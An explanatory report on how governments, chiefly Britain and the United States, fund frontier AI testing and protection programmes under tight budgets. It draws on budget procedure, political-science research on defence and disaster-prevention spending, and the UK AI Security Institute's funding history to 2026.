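# How governments fund frontier AI security when domestic budgets are tight

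## What frontier AI security spending is and how budgets decide it

A frontier AI security programme is publicly funded work to test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities, or to protect the public against misuse of those systems or loss of control over them. "Frontier" refers to the few general-purpose models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that are more capable than any others available at the time. Governments began to pay for this work in 2023, when Britain set up a testing body, and several others followed. The sums are small for public spending, but they come out of the same budgets as hospitals, pensions and armed forces. Many of these governments are under fiscal pressure, meaning that revenue, borrowing costs or fiscal rules leave them too little room to meet both existing commitments and new demands.

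The fate of such a programme may depend on the threat itself, the state of the economy, budget rules, organised supporters or public opinion. Telling these influences apart requires being clear about which money counts as frontier AI security spending and who has the power to grant it.

### Testing, protection and purchasing

Announcements of "AI security" money tend to combine three kinds of spending. One is testing, in which government staff get access to a model and try to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it slips out of its operators' control. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines leading systems before their public release, advises the British and allied governments on what it finds, and pays for outside research. In 2025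 the UK government narrowed the institute's focus to the most serious risks, dropping bias and freedom of speech, so its remit is narrower than the everyday phrase "AI safety" suggests.

Protection means making an attack fail, or do less damage, even when the attacker has a capable model. Examples include detecting disease outbreaks earlier, stockpiling medical countermeasures and fixing software flaws in a power grid, none of which requires examining an AI model.

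Purchasing is spending on AI for the government's own use or to build up a domestic industry, such as software for an army, an assistant for the tax office, stakes in start-ups, or courses in chip design. The definition above excludes it because it is meant to increase military capability or economic growth, and it would have advocates even if no AI system were dangerous. It is also much larger than the other two categories, especially in American defence, so a combined total could rise steeply while spending on testing fell.

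The boundary is not always clear. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to work on a wide range of biological risks, including AI-enabled ones, and to speed up vaccine development, according to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. This report counts the lab as protection, though much of this work would be worth funding against natural epidemics even if AI did not exist.

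The package that includes this lab mixes the categories. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists items that add up to about £621 million, of which £120 million is for testing and £295 million for protection. The remaining £206 million, a third of the total, goes to items such as an investment fund for British AI companies, a chip-design academy, research on the economics of AI and a prize for useful applications. This split is approximate because £60 million of the £206 million is for a procurement scheme that covers both health care and AI security. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* labels the whole amount as security, although the article lists the industrial items individually.

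The Treasury's case for presenting the money this way is that firms and public services will adopt AI only if infrastructure can withstand AI-enabled threats, which makes security a condition of growth. That may well be right, and it probably helps a minister win the money. But readers can't tell from the headline whether a government has put more into testing, because the same headline would fit a package with no testing in it.

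Totals can also look larger for reasons unrelated to how spending is categorised. The Treasury's release gives a three-year period for the £23 million for economic research but no period for the £120 million for testing, so a reader cannot work out the annual testing budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are an in-kind contribution, meaning services instead of money, so they cannot pay salaries. In November 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI to power national renewal* listed public commitments, including up to £137 million for AI in science, alongside £24.25 billion of private investment. The same £137 million appears in the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, with a note that ministers had already announced it.

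### How a British department gets its money

In Britain, the budget process starts with the government's own limits on borrowing. *Budget delivers large increases in spending, tax and borrowing*, an assessment of the October 2024 Budget by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official independent forecaster, sets out the two current rules. Within five years, the government must cover day-to-day spending from revenue, known as balancing the current budget, and its net financial liabilities must be falling relative to the size of the economy. The OBR forecast at the time that the government would meet the first rule by £10 billion and the second by £16 billion, margins known as fiscal headroom.

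Headroom is the difference between two very large forecasts, so it can change a lot even when ministers don't change their plans. Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026) reports a fall from £23.6 billion in March 2026 to £15 billion in October, after a war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. To keep to the fiscal rules, a chancellor then has to raise taxes, hold down spending or accept a smaller margin.

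The Budget sets the path of total spending. A spending review then divides up the part that departments control, fixing their budgets for several years at once. Fraser of Allander Institute's *The upcoming Spending Review and the Treasury's history of expenditure control* (2025) describes the review as the point at which the government allocates actual cash to its priorities. Each department receives a departmental expenditure limit. According to Resolution Foundation's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), these limits cover about half of all public spending; most of the other half is pensions, benefits and debt interest, which no department can simply hold to a fixed sum because they depend on entitlements and interest rates.

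A limit has two parts, one for day-to-day spending and one for capital. The UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed the day-to-day part until 2028-29 and the capital part until 2029-30. Salaries usually count as day-to-day spending and machines as capital, though British public accounts also treat much research spending as capital. Either part can therefore constrain a testing body's budget.

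Each year the government asks the House of Commons to authorise that year's portion of the plans, as it did in April 2026 with HM Treasury's *Main Supply Estimates 2026 to 2027* (2026). The Commons may refuse or reduce the request but not increase it, and in practice it approves what the government proposes. By then, departments and the Treasury have already settled the main decisions between them. Even a department with money in its budget may need the Treasury's permission to spend it. The Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* describes a delegated limit for each department, below which the department typically does not need explicit Treasury consent. Large or unusual projects go back to the Treasury for approval.

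A settlement for several years is more secure than a yearly vote, but chancellors do reopen it. The 2025 Budget required departments to find a further £2.8 billion of savings in 2028-29, about 0.5% of the budgets that the spending review had set a few months earlier. The health service and the Ministry of Defence could keep what they saved, according to Civil Service World's *Departments asked to find extra £4.9bn in efficiencies* (2025). LBC's *Healey tells ministers to prepare to make cuts* quotes a new chancellor, John Healey, telling colleagues in the summer of 2026 to pay for new plans "within the budgets they’ve already got". His October Budget then cut departments' capital budgets by 1% for 2027-28 to 2029-30. According to LBC's *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts*, the cut was meant to raise about £3 billion towards a gap in the defence investment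 plan.

### How Congress grants money

The US government funds programmes through a series of laws that are easily confused. An authorisation creates a programme or sets a spending ceiling for it, but the money comes from a separate law, an appropriation, which normally covers one fiscal year, beginning on 1 October. Hypothetically, if Congress authorised 60 million dollars a year for a laboratory, the laboratory would have nothing to spend until an appropriation followed, and Congress might then appropriate 60 million, 12 million or nothing. Journalists often report the authorised figure, partly because it comes earlier and is usually larger.

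Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, and Congress can provide more or less than the request. Each chamber's appropriations committee divides an overall total among its twelve subcommittees, each of which drafts one bill. This division constrains spending in much the same way as the British departmental limit. The American AI testing centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, so its money comes from the bill that also pays for the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the space agency NASA. A member of Congress who wants more for testing has to take it from something else in that bill or persuade the full committee to give the subcommittee a bigger share.

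Congress frequently misses its deadline and then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies mostly at the previous year's level. An established programme can operate this way for some months, though inflation erodes its budget. A new programme is worse off because it had little or no funding the previous year, and continuing resolutions generally forbid agencies to start new activities unless Congress writes in an exception. If Congress passes neither an appropriation nor a continuing resolution, the affected agencies must suspend most of their work.

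Congress can also provide money outside the yearly round, through reconciliation or a supplemental appropriation. Reconciliation lets certain budget measures pass the Senate by simple majority, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. A party with narrow control of both chambers can use it to provide several years' money at once, if the measure is really about spending or revenue. A supplemental appropriation is extra money, usually voted after an emergency. Congress often labels this money emergency spending, which exempts it from any ceiling on the regular bills. A programme that can be tied to a recent disaster may therefore get money that does not come out of other programmes' shares.

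A British testing body mainly has to convince its own department and the Treasury, but a hostile or indifferent chancellor can undo its funding settlement without a public vote. An American one has to persuade many more people to fund it every year, but a few well-placed legislators can save it against the president's wishes.

### Why a small programme still has to compete

If the government spent the entire £120 million for British testing in a single year, it would use 0.8% of the £15 billion of headroom. That is too little to determine whether it meets its fiscal rules or to worry bond investors, so it is not obvious why a tight national budget should matter to such a programme.

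A frontier AI security programme competes for money within its department's spending limit, not against the national deficit, and most of that limit is already committed. Suppose a department has a limit of 1,000, of which 950 goes on commitments it cannot easily drop, such as salaries, signed contracts and research grants already awarded. If the limit rises by 1% while the cost of those commitments rises by 3%, the amount left for everything else falls from 50 to 31.5.

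| | This year | Next year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's limit | 1,000 | 1,010 | +1% |
| Existing commitments | 950 | 978.5 | +3% |
| Left for everything else | 50 | 31.5 | −37% |

The department's budget has gone up, as a minister can truthfully tell Parliament, but the money for anything new or optional has fallen by more than a third.

The effect depends mostly on how much of the limit is already committed. If commitments take up a share *c* of the limit and grow at rate *h* while the limit grows at rate *g*, the remainder changes by (*g* − *ch*) / (1 − *c*). With the figures above, that is (0.01 − 0.0285) / 0.05, or −37%. If the department had committed only 800 of its 1,000, the same growth rates would have cut the remainder by 7%, from 200 to 186. In a department with many long contracts and permanent staff, a mild budget squeeze can therefore mean a severe cut to the newest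 programmes.

Now suppose that a testing programme costs 10 and the minister protects its budget (a ring-fence). Because this adds no money, everything else in the flexible part drops from 40 to 21.5, a cut of 46% instead of 37%. The officials who run those other programmes have good reason to ask what the testing has achieved. Only an increase in the department's limit avoids the deeper cuts, and the department must compete with other departments for that increase, at the Treasury or in the full appropriations committee.

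Those rivals are often better placed. London Loves Business' *UK spending cuts loom as Chancellor signals ‘hard decisions’ to fund defence* reports that, after the October 2026 Budget, the OBR's chairman warned that British departments outside defence, health and education could face cuts of around 2.6% after inflation over the last three years of the forecast. That figure depends on ministers keeping their promises to the protected areas. The science department, which houses the testing institute, is not protected.

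### Why prevention is hard to defend in a budget

It helps a programme competing for public money to have results to show. A hospital can count operations and a navy can count ships, but a successful security programme prevents an event that was unlikely anyway, which is harder to demonstrate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe costing the world 100,000 has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and that a programme costing 10 a year halves that chance. The expected benefit is 500 a year, fifty times the cost. But the chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years is about 95% with the programme and about 90% without it. A Treasury official looking back would most likely see a quiet decade either way, and could not tell whether the money had done anything. The problem is worse for AI than for floods or fires, where long records give at least a rough idea of the starting risk. Nobody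 has such a record for AI-enabled catastrophes, so people would dispute both the 1% risk and the claim that the programme halves it.

The same weakness affects prevention in general, including kinds with far better evidence. In October 2024 the think tanks Demos and the Institute for Government, the accountancy body CIPFA and the Health Foundation, a charity, wrote to the then chancellor, complaining that prevention keeps becoming "a casualty of pressures on day-to-day budgets" (quoted in Ames, 2024, *Reeves urged to promote prevention spending in Budget*). They proposed a third kind of departmental limit, for prevention alone. CIPFA's *Open letter to the Chancellor on prevention spending* (2024) cites as a precedent Gordon Brown's separation of capital from day-to-day budgets in 1998, which stopped ministers from taking money from investment in the same way. The Health Foundation's *Revenue,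 capital, prevention* argues that a separate category would first of all provide a baseline, so that Parliament could see when a department cut its preventive work.

The Budget of October 2026 created a separate spending limit for prevention, which Demos had proposed. Demos' *What Burnham’s ‘buying-time’ Budget actually means for next year’s hard economic choices* (2026) welcomes it as a radical change. Few details are available so far. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of a Guardian article, reports that prevention will have its own line in the next spending review and that departments will have to justify each project they want to count. It is not yet clear whether AI testing would qualify. The usual case for the category is that early spending saves money later, as when family support centres reduce the cost of benefits, health care and prisons. A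 testing institute can claim to reduce a risk, but it would struggle to identify a specific saving for another department. A separate limit also doesn't protect money from cuts. The same Budget took 1% from capital spending, which has had its own limit since 1998.

Protection against a global catastrophe closely fits what economists call a public good. One person can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. Everyone gains a little, including people who paid nothing, so no particular group has a strong reason to lobby for it the way a contractor lobbies for a weapons order.

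This gives countries a reason to wait for one another to pay. In the invented example, a country that would bear 5% of the worldwide loss gains 25 a year from the programme, so it is worth paying the full 10 alone. A country that would bear 1% gains only 5, so it would lose by paying alone, even though the world would gain 500. Once the larger country has paid, the smaller one gets the reduction in risk for nothing. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, but when it finds a dangerous flaw in an American model and the company fixes it, users in every country are safer.

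The problem is less severe for some kinds of work. A government that tests models itself gains expertise and early warning that it need not share in full. With protective work, an even larger share of the benefit often stays in the country that funds it. A centre that finds weaknesses in Britain's infrastructure mostly benefits Britain, and a minister can point to the hospital or water company whose systems it helped to repair.

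## What research finds about security spending in hard times

Governments have funded frontier AI security for only a few years, too short a record to test statistically what raises or lowers its budgets. Defence and disaster prevention have much longer records, which political scientists have used to study whether military spending crowds out welfare, how public opinion responds to budgets, and whether voters reward governments for preventing harm.

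### Guns versus butter

"Guns versus butter" is the traditional name for the question of whether military spending comes at the expense of welfare. Simple accounting shows why the answer isn't obvious. Whatever a government spends has to come from revenue or borrowing:

military + welfare + everything else = revenue + borrowing

A government that increases military spending can avoid cutting welfare by raising taxes, borrowing more or cutting other spending. It has to cut welfare only when it can't or won't cover the full increase in these ways.

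Early work by the political scientist Bruce Russett had suggested that US military build-ups reduced spending on health and education. He tested this with regressions on federal budgets from 1941 to 1979 in *Defense Expenditures and National Well-being* (1982) and found no consistent relationship. *The Illusion of Choice* (1983), by Domke, Eichenberg and Kelleher, compared the United States, Britain, France and West Germany from 1948 to 1978 and also found little sign of a regular trade-off. However, both studies mostly cover years of strong growth, when rising revenue let governments pay for both kinds of spending, so they are weaker evidence about a decade of slow growth and high debt.

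Military and welfare spending may rise together. Whitten and Williams (2011), in *Buttery Guns and Welfare Hawks*, point out that military budgets pay wages and keep factories open, so a government can use them as "welfare policy in disguise". They analysed military spending as a share of GDP in 19 advanced democracies between 1952 and 1997, and scored each government on how generous it wanted welfare to be and how hawkish it was on foreign policy. Governments that favoured generous welfare tended to spend more on the military even in peacetime. Those that favoured austerity increased military spending only when their country was in an international conflict.

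The effect is small in any one year but accumulates over time. The supporting tables of *Buttery Guns and Welfare Hawks* repeat the analysis with four more countries, including the United States. In this larger sample, a government ten points more generous on the welfare scale spent about 0.07% of GDP more on the military in its first year. About 93% of the level of military spending carried over from one year to the next, so the difference would eventually reach about 1% of GDP, but only if such governments stayed in power for decades.

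Economic growth seemed to matter less than threats and governing parties. Military spending was slightly higher after a year of faster growth, but this association was statistically weak and appeared only when the sample included the four countries. However, a year's growth rate is a crude measure of fiscal pressure, and the models don't include debt, interest costs or fiscal rules.

Historical studies of rearmament also suggest that governments usually fund it without cutting welfare. In 2025 Johannes Marzian and Christoph Trebesch, economists at Germany's Kiel Institute, examined budget records going back to the nineteenth century. They concluded that governments had paid for large build-ups mainly by borrowing and raising taxes, and less by cutting other programmes. In the United States, the Truman administration paid for much of the Korean War through higher taxes, while the Reagan administration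 borrowed heavily for its 1980s build-up and also cut some social programmes.

The choice depends partly on who governs. Kevin Narizny, whose work adambrown.info summarises, compared eight periods of rearmament in Britain, France and the United States between 1895 and 1986. In all but one, left-wing governments did more than conservative ones to strengthen the armed forces. This fits Whitten and Williams's result, since the left is usually more willing to raise taxes and use the state to create jobs. According to the summary, Narizny neglects how much conservatives can profit from defence contracts, which should make them keener on rearmament than his argument implies.

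### Why the studies disagree

Results depend partly on how many years a study covers. A government that borrows for a military build-up may leave welfare spending untouched that year and then pay interest for the next twenty. A study that compares only that year's military and welfare budgets will miss the interest, but a study that tracks the debt may capture it.

War also changes the relationship between military and civilian spending. A mass war takes so much labour, material and tax revenue that civilian programmes can hardly avoid losing out. Yet ScienceNordic's *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century* describes research that found mass war had helped the welfare state to grow across the industrialised world. Governments needed healthy recruits, and afterwards they had veterans and widows to support. A study could therefore find a trade-off if its data ended with the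 war, but the opposite if they ran ten years longer.

The answer can even depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a government spends 100, including 20 on the military and 40 on welfare, and then borrows 10 more for the military.

| | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 20 | 30 | 20% | 27% |
| Welfare | 40 | 40 | 40% | 36% |
| Everything else | 40 | 40 | 40% | 36% |
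| Total | 100 | 110 | | |

Welfare's share of the budget has fallen by four percentage points, but its funding hasn't been cut. A researcher would therefore find a trade-off when using budget shares but not when using total spending. Whitten and Williams's results also depended on the measure. When they measured military spending in millions of dollars instead of as a share of GDP, neither a government's ideology nor its involvement in conflict had a clear effect, although the countries and years were almost the same. They prefer the share because dollar totals rise over time in nearly every country, and two series that both rise can appear related when they aren't.

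The results of this research are mostly reassuring, but they have a serious limitation when applied to a frontier AI security programme. They cover national governments, which can tax and borrow, whereas a programme competes for money within a department's fixed budget. A government could maintain both military and civilian spending while its AI testing institute lost money to other science projects.

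The idea of welfare in disguise also does little to support funding for testing. Building a frigate keeps a shipyard busy for years, and the local member of parliament will fight for it, whereas a testing institute employs a small number of specialists, most of whom could easily find work elsewhere. If ministers value AI spending for the jobs it supports, they have more reason to fund chip factories and data centres than testing.

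### The public as a thermostat

Public opinion could still protect a programme that has few workers or contractors to defend it. The best-known account of how opinion and budgets interact is *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room is warm enough. Wlezien's idea was that voters behave similarly. They ask for more spending when a budget is below the level they want, and the demand weakens as the budget rises. For any year,

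*R* = *D* − *S*

where *R* is how much more spending the public wants, *D* is the level it would prefer and *S* is the actual level. A negative *R* means that people want less.

Few people could name their ideal defence budget in dollars, so surveys don't usually measure *D*. They ask whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount, which gives a measure of *R*. Wlezien could then estimate

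*R* = *a* + *bS* + *cW* + *e*

Here *W* stands for outside events that change what people want, such as a more threatening Soviet Union, *e* is the error, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers to estimate from the data. The thermostat model holds if *b* is negative, so that higher spending lowers the demand for more. Using American surveys from the early 1970s onwards, Wlezien found this pattern for defence and for a group of social programmes, most clearly for defence. Around 1980 a majority of Americans thought the country spent too little on the military, and within a few years of Reagan's build-up that majority had disappeared.

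The model implies that polls are easy to misread. Suppose the public wants 100 spent on AI security and the government spends 40, so that *R* is 60. If the government then raises spending to 80, *R* drops to 20. People still want 100 spent, but a newspaper might report that they have lost interest in AI risk. If a serious incident then raises the preferred level to 150, *R* climbs to 70 even though the budget has doubled.

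The thermostat model depends on people having some idea of what the government spends. They can tell roughly whether the country is building up its armed forces, because the news covers it constantly. But the £120 million for British testing is less than a hundredth of one per cent of a year's public spending, and hardly any voter would notice if it doubled or halved. The model therefore predicts that increasing the budget of a new, small programme will do little to satisfy public demand for action on AI, and that cutting it will create little demand to restore the money. General alarm about AI could still help indirectly by pushing ministers to act, but they might respond with a new law or a summit and leave the testing budget unchanged.

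### Long stillness and sudden jumps

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, two American political scientists, found that budgets seldom adjust as gradually as the thermostat model describes. In work collected in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they plotted on one chart the yearly percentage changes, after inflation, in each category of the US federal budget since the Second World War. If budgets adjusted steadily to many independent pressures, the chart should have looked like a bell curve, with many moderate changes. Instead it had a tall, narrow peak close to zero, few moderate changes, and far more very large ones than a bell curve would produce. They and their colleagues later found the same shape in other countries' budgets.

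Their explanation is that a legislature or cabinet can deal seriously with only a few issues at a time, and many people can block any change, so most budgets stay close to last year's figure. Problems can therefore build up for years without much response, until a disaster or a change of government puts one at the top of the agenda. The response is then large because it makes up for years of delay, as American biodefence spending did after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

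A new programme begins with such a jump, from zero. If it then follows the usual pattern, its budget will stay nearly level for years, and its initial funding will matter more than any later negotiation. This is a problem for AI testing, because the workload grows with the number and complexity of models. If the cost of testing the leading models rose by 20% a year while the budget only kept pace with inflation, after five years the budget would pay for about 40% of the testing it covered at the start.

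Small budgets are also more prone to extreme changes. A minister can double a £20 million programme with a sum that is tiny next to a health department's budget, and can abolish the programme almost as easily. The model can't predict when a jump will come or which programme will benefit. After an AI-enabled cyberattack, the money might go to the testing institute, but it might equally go to the police, the armed forces or a new agency.

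### Whether voters reward prevention

If spending usually jumps after disasters, a programme meant to prevent them will have difficulty getting funded. The most influential evidence on this comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which combines presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and storm, flood and earthquake damage across 3,141 American counties. The paper separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. It compares each county with itself over time and controls for whatever affected the whole country in a given election.

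When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

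Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and cut later damage by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. That counts the benefits from only one four-year cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than savings today. Assuming 6% annual wear and 4% annual interest, the benefit shrinks by about a third each cycle, and the total comes to about $15 for each dollar.

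These figures are rough, and the statistical margin of error around the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13. The $7.37 also averages only projects the government chose to fund, so if officials chose the best ones first, the next project would return less. Neither point overturns the conclusion, since even $1.60 is a good return. But the $15 doesn't transfer to AI security, because it depends on events, such as floods, that are frequent enough for researchers to measure what defences save.

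Healy and Malhotra also found that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may have been rewarding the payments more than a quick response to disaster. Testing an AI model or repairing a water company's software pays nothing to individuals, so on this evidence both would struggle to win votes, even straight after an attack.

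Relief spending also went where disasters had done damage, but preparedness spending did not clearly rise there. After the attacks of September 2001, federal grants to fire departments grew quickly, mostly because of terrorism. Spending on all other preparedness fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, and Healy and Malhotra think the shift in priorities towards terrorism explains the fall. Governments can evidently move money from programmes against an older danger to programmes against a new one, which matters when AI joins a list of threats that already includes terrorism, pandemics and war.

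### What voters want and what they notice

Later studies that asked people directly found more support for prevention than the election results imply. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, had 2,618 Americans divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation, although the federal government had spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparation. Respondents who were told how much of Hurricane Katrina's damage could have been prevented by preparing gave preparation about $5 million more. Living through a disaster made no consistent difference. If the same holds for AI, an incident may change what politicians pay attention to without making its victims more supportive of prevention.

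Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge Healy and Malhotra more directly. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, asking about disease as well as natural disasters. In the first survey, 69% preferred prevention to relief and 20% preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention, and it remained more popular than relief after respondents read arguments for relief.

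In another test, respondents rated an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. The share who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points when the money went to prevention, compared with 1.5 points when it went to relief.

People who approve of prevention in a survey may still base their votes on something else. To check this, Gilens and colleagues collected state referendums on disaster preparedness since 1990. They found that voters had approved 82% of those that legislatures put on the ballot at general elections, compared with 75% of all such referendums. Some of the measures cost billions of dollars. But there were only eleven of them, nine of which passed, so one more defeat would have lowered the approval rate to 73%. Some also followed a recent disaster, when supporters had the most reason to expect a win.

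The two sets of findings are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Healy and Malhotra measured reactions to spending that most voters probably never knew about, and had no data on news coverage, whereas Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done. Politicians may also be misjudging their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor finding that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Legislators who believe this have little reason to advertise preventive work, which gives voters even less chance to reward it.

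This result is more hopeful for AI security than the 2009 study alone, but it depends on publicity that a testing body can't always provide, because some of its findings are too dangerous to publish and others are commercially confidential. AI risks are also less familiar to people than a river named in a referendum on a flood barrier.

### What polls on AI have measured

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported the same year that 72% of people in Britain would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it.

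A finance ministry can't tell from this kind of concern what people would give up. Gallup came closer to measuring this in 2025, when it found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. That question includes a real tradeoff, but the delay falls first on AI companies and their customers, so taxpayers could agree to it without expecting to pay anything.

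The largest recent test of opinion was the US midterm election of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor. It also reports that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

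Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as about data centres, while the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe it as about AI and data centres. The difference matters because someone can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity prices and have no opinion on whether AI could help a terrorist. Nazzaro and Frazin quote campaigners who mentioned energy bills, lost jobs and the influence of large technology companies. For many voters, then, opposition to data centres was probably part of their worry about living costs.

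When pollsters asked people to rank issues, AI either ranked lower or wasn't an option. NBC also asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from a list of six. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, gives the economy 39% and the state of democracy 33%, followed by immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime. AI was not on the list, so we can't tell from this poll how many people would have chosen it. In a CBS News exit poll (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor in their vote, well above the 56% for data centres in the NBC poll. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters, which The Free Press Journal also mentions, found strong opposition to data centres but ranked them below living costs, immigration and the economy.

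The Free Press Journal reports 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres in ten states, with voters siding against the industry in all but one. These measures asked people to stop or slow construction, whereas the flood and earthquake referendums that Gilens and colleagues collected asked voters to approve public spending, some of it through bonds that taxpayers would have to repay. Support for restricting data centres is therefore weak evidence of how people would vote on public spending.

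None of these AI questions required people to weigh public money for AI security against higher taxes, hospital care or help with energy bills. Researchers do ask such questions about defence. Sacchi, Buzzelli and de la Porte, in *‘Guns versus butter’ in public opinion*, surveyed people in ten democracies about the trade-off between military and social spending. Williams (2019), in *Guns Yield Butter*, used 59 surveys from 27 countries to examine whether people see the two as rivals, and proposed that this depends on whether they see the government as an important creator of jobs. A comparable question about AI would need to specify the amount and who pays, as Gilens and colleagues did with their tax-raising governor.

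## Britain's AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI testing institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million in start-up funding in April 2023. Ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and use foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, as well as make them safe. It soon concentrated on the risks of the most advanced systems, and in November 2023 the government turned it into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute. Ministers promised to continue its 2024-25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

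### A smaller budget in a growing department

Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, gave the institute £240 million in the 2025 review, out of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The plan also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, and a twentyfold expansion of the computing power available to researchers.

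The £240 million is more than twice the original grant, but it is spread over four years. In figures published that October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. According to a footnote, the money is meant to "maintain current operations".

In cash, the drop from £66 million to £60 million is 9%. Inflation then reduces what the £60 million can buy. If prices rise by 2% a year, the budget in 2029/30 as a fraction of the 2025/26 budget is

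60 / (66 × 1.02⁴) ≈ 0.84

which is a cut of about 16% in real terms. With 3% inflation it would be 19%. Keeping the 2025/26 budget level in real terms at 2% inflation would have taken about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than the institute received. The earlier figure may have included one-off costs, in which case the same operations could continue on less. But the institute's workload is growing, so even a level budget would have bought less complete testing.

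DSIT as a whole planned to spend £58.5 billion on research over the four years, an increase in real terms, with 0.4% of that total going to the institute. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, was due to get 13% more cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs speculative projects, was due to have its budget more than doubled. Of the nine bodies and programmes DSIT listed, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU programmes were due to end the period with less cash. The EU figure fell largely because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending and an automatic correction was reducing what Britain owed.

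Spending on AI for the government's own use also grew. According to Biometric Update's *UK boosts digital transformation spending with increased DSIT funding*, the department's day-to-day budget rose by £242 million in 2026-27. That included £38 million more for a group of public-sector AI and data projects, an increase equal to more than half the institute's budget. Fiscal pressure therefore can't fully explain the institute's settlement, because the department had more money and ministers preferred to spend it on other things.

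DSIT described these figures as a guide and kept the right to move money between years, or away from programmes that underspend or underperform.

### What the extra £120 million adds

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half its four-year settlement. The Treasury did not say which years the money covers, and its effect depends heavily on this. The table adds the money to the existing £60 million a year, assuming equal instalments starting in 2027/28 and 2% inflation.

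| Period of the £120 million | Extra each year | Budget in 2029/30 | Real change from 2025/26 to 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money | none | £60m | −16% |
| Two years | £60m | £60m | −16% |
| Three years | £40m | £100m | +40% |
| Five years | £24m | £84m | +18% |

If the funding covered two years, the institute's budget would double and then fall straback to its earlier level. The institute would then have to dismiss any permanent staff it had hired with the extra money or find other money to pay them, so managers would probably spend much of the budget on equipment and outside contracts. If the funding covered three or five years, the institute would have considerably more a year than in 2025/26, even after inflation.

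It is also unclear whether this is new money. The Treasury called it additional, meaning on top of the institute's existing funding, but it might have come from another programme in the same department. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a commentary by the trade association for British technology companies, describes the funding for AI security and cyber defence as new but the quantum funding as repackaged, which suggests that techUK was not simply repeating the government's wording. However, techUK had lobbied for the institute to get more, and its commentary does not say where the money came from.

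HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) leaves open whether the £120 million came from the Treasury's reserves or from other science projects. It describes all its policies as fully funded over the forecast, which means that the government's plans for tax, spending and borrowing cover the combined cost. John Healey, Reeves's successor as chancellor, had told ministers that summer to pay for new plans out of existing budgets, so at least some reallocation is plausible.

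### What else the package contains

The institute was one of four security programmes in the October announcement.

| Programme | £ million | Use |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab; £65m for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
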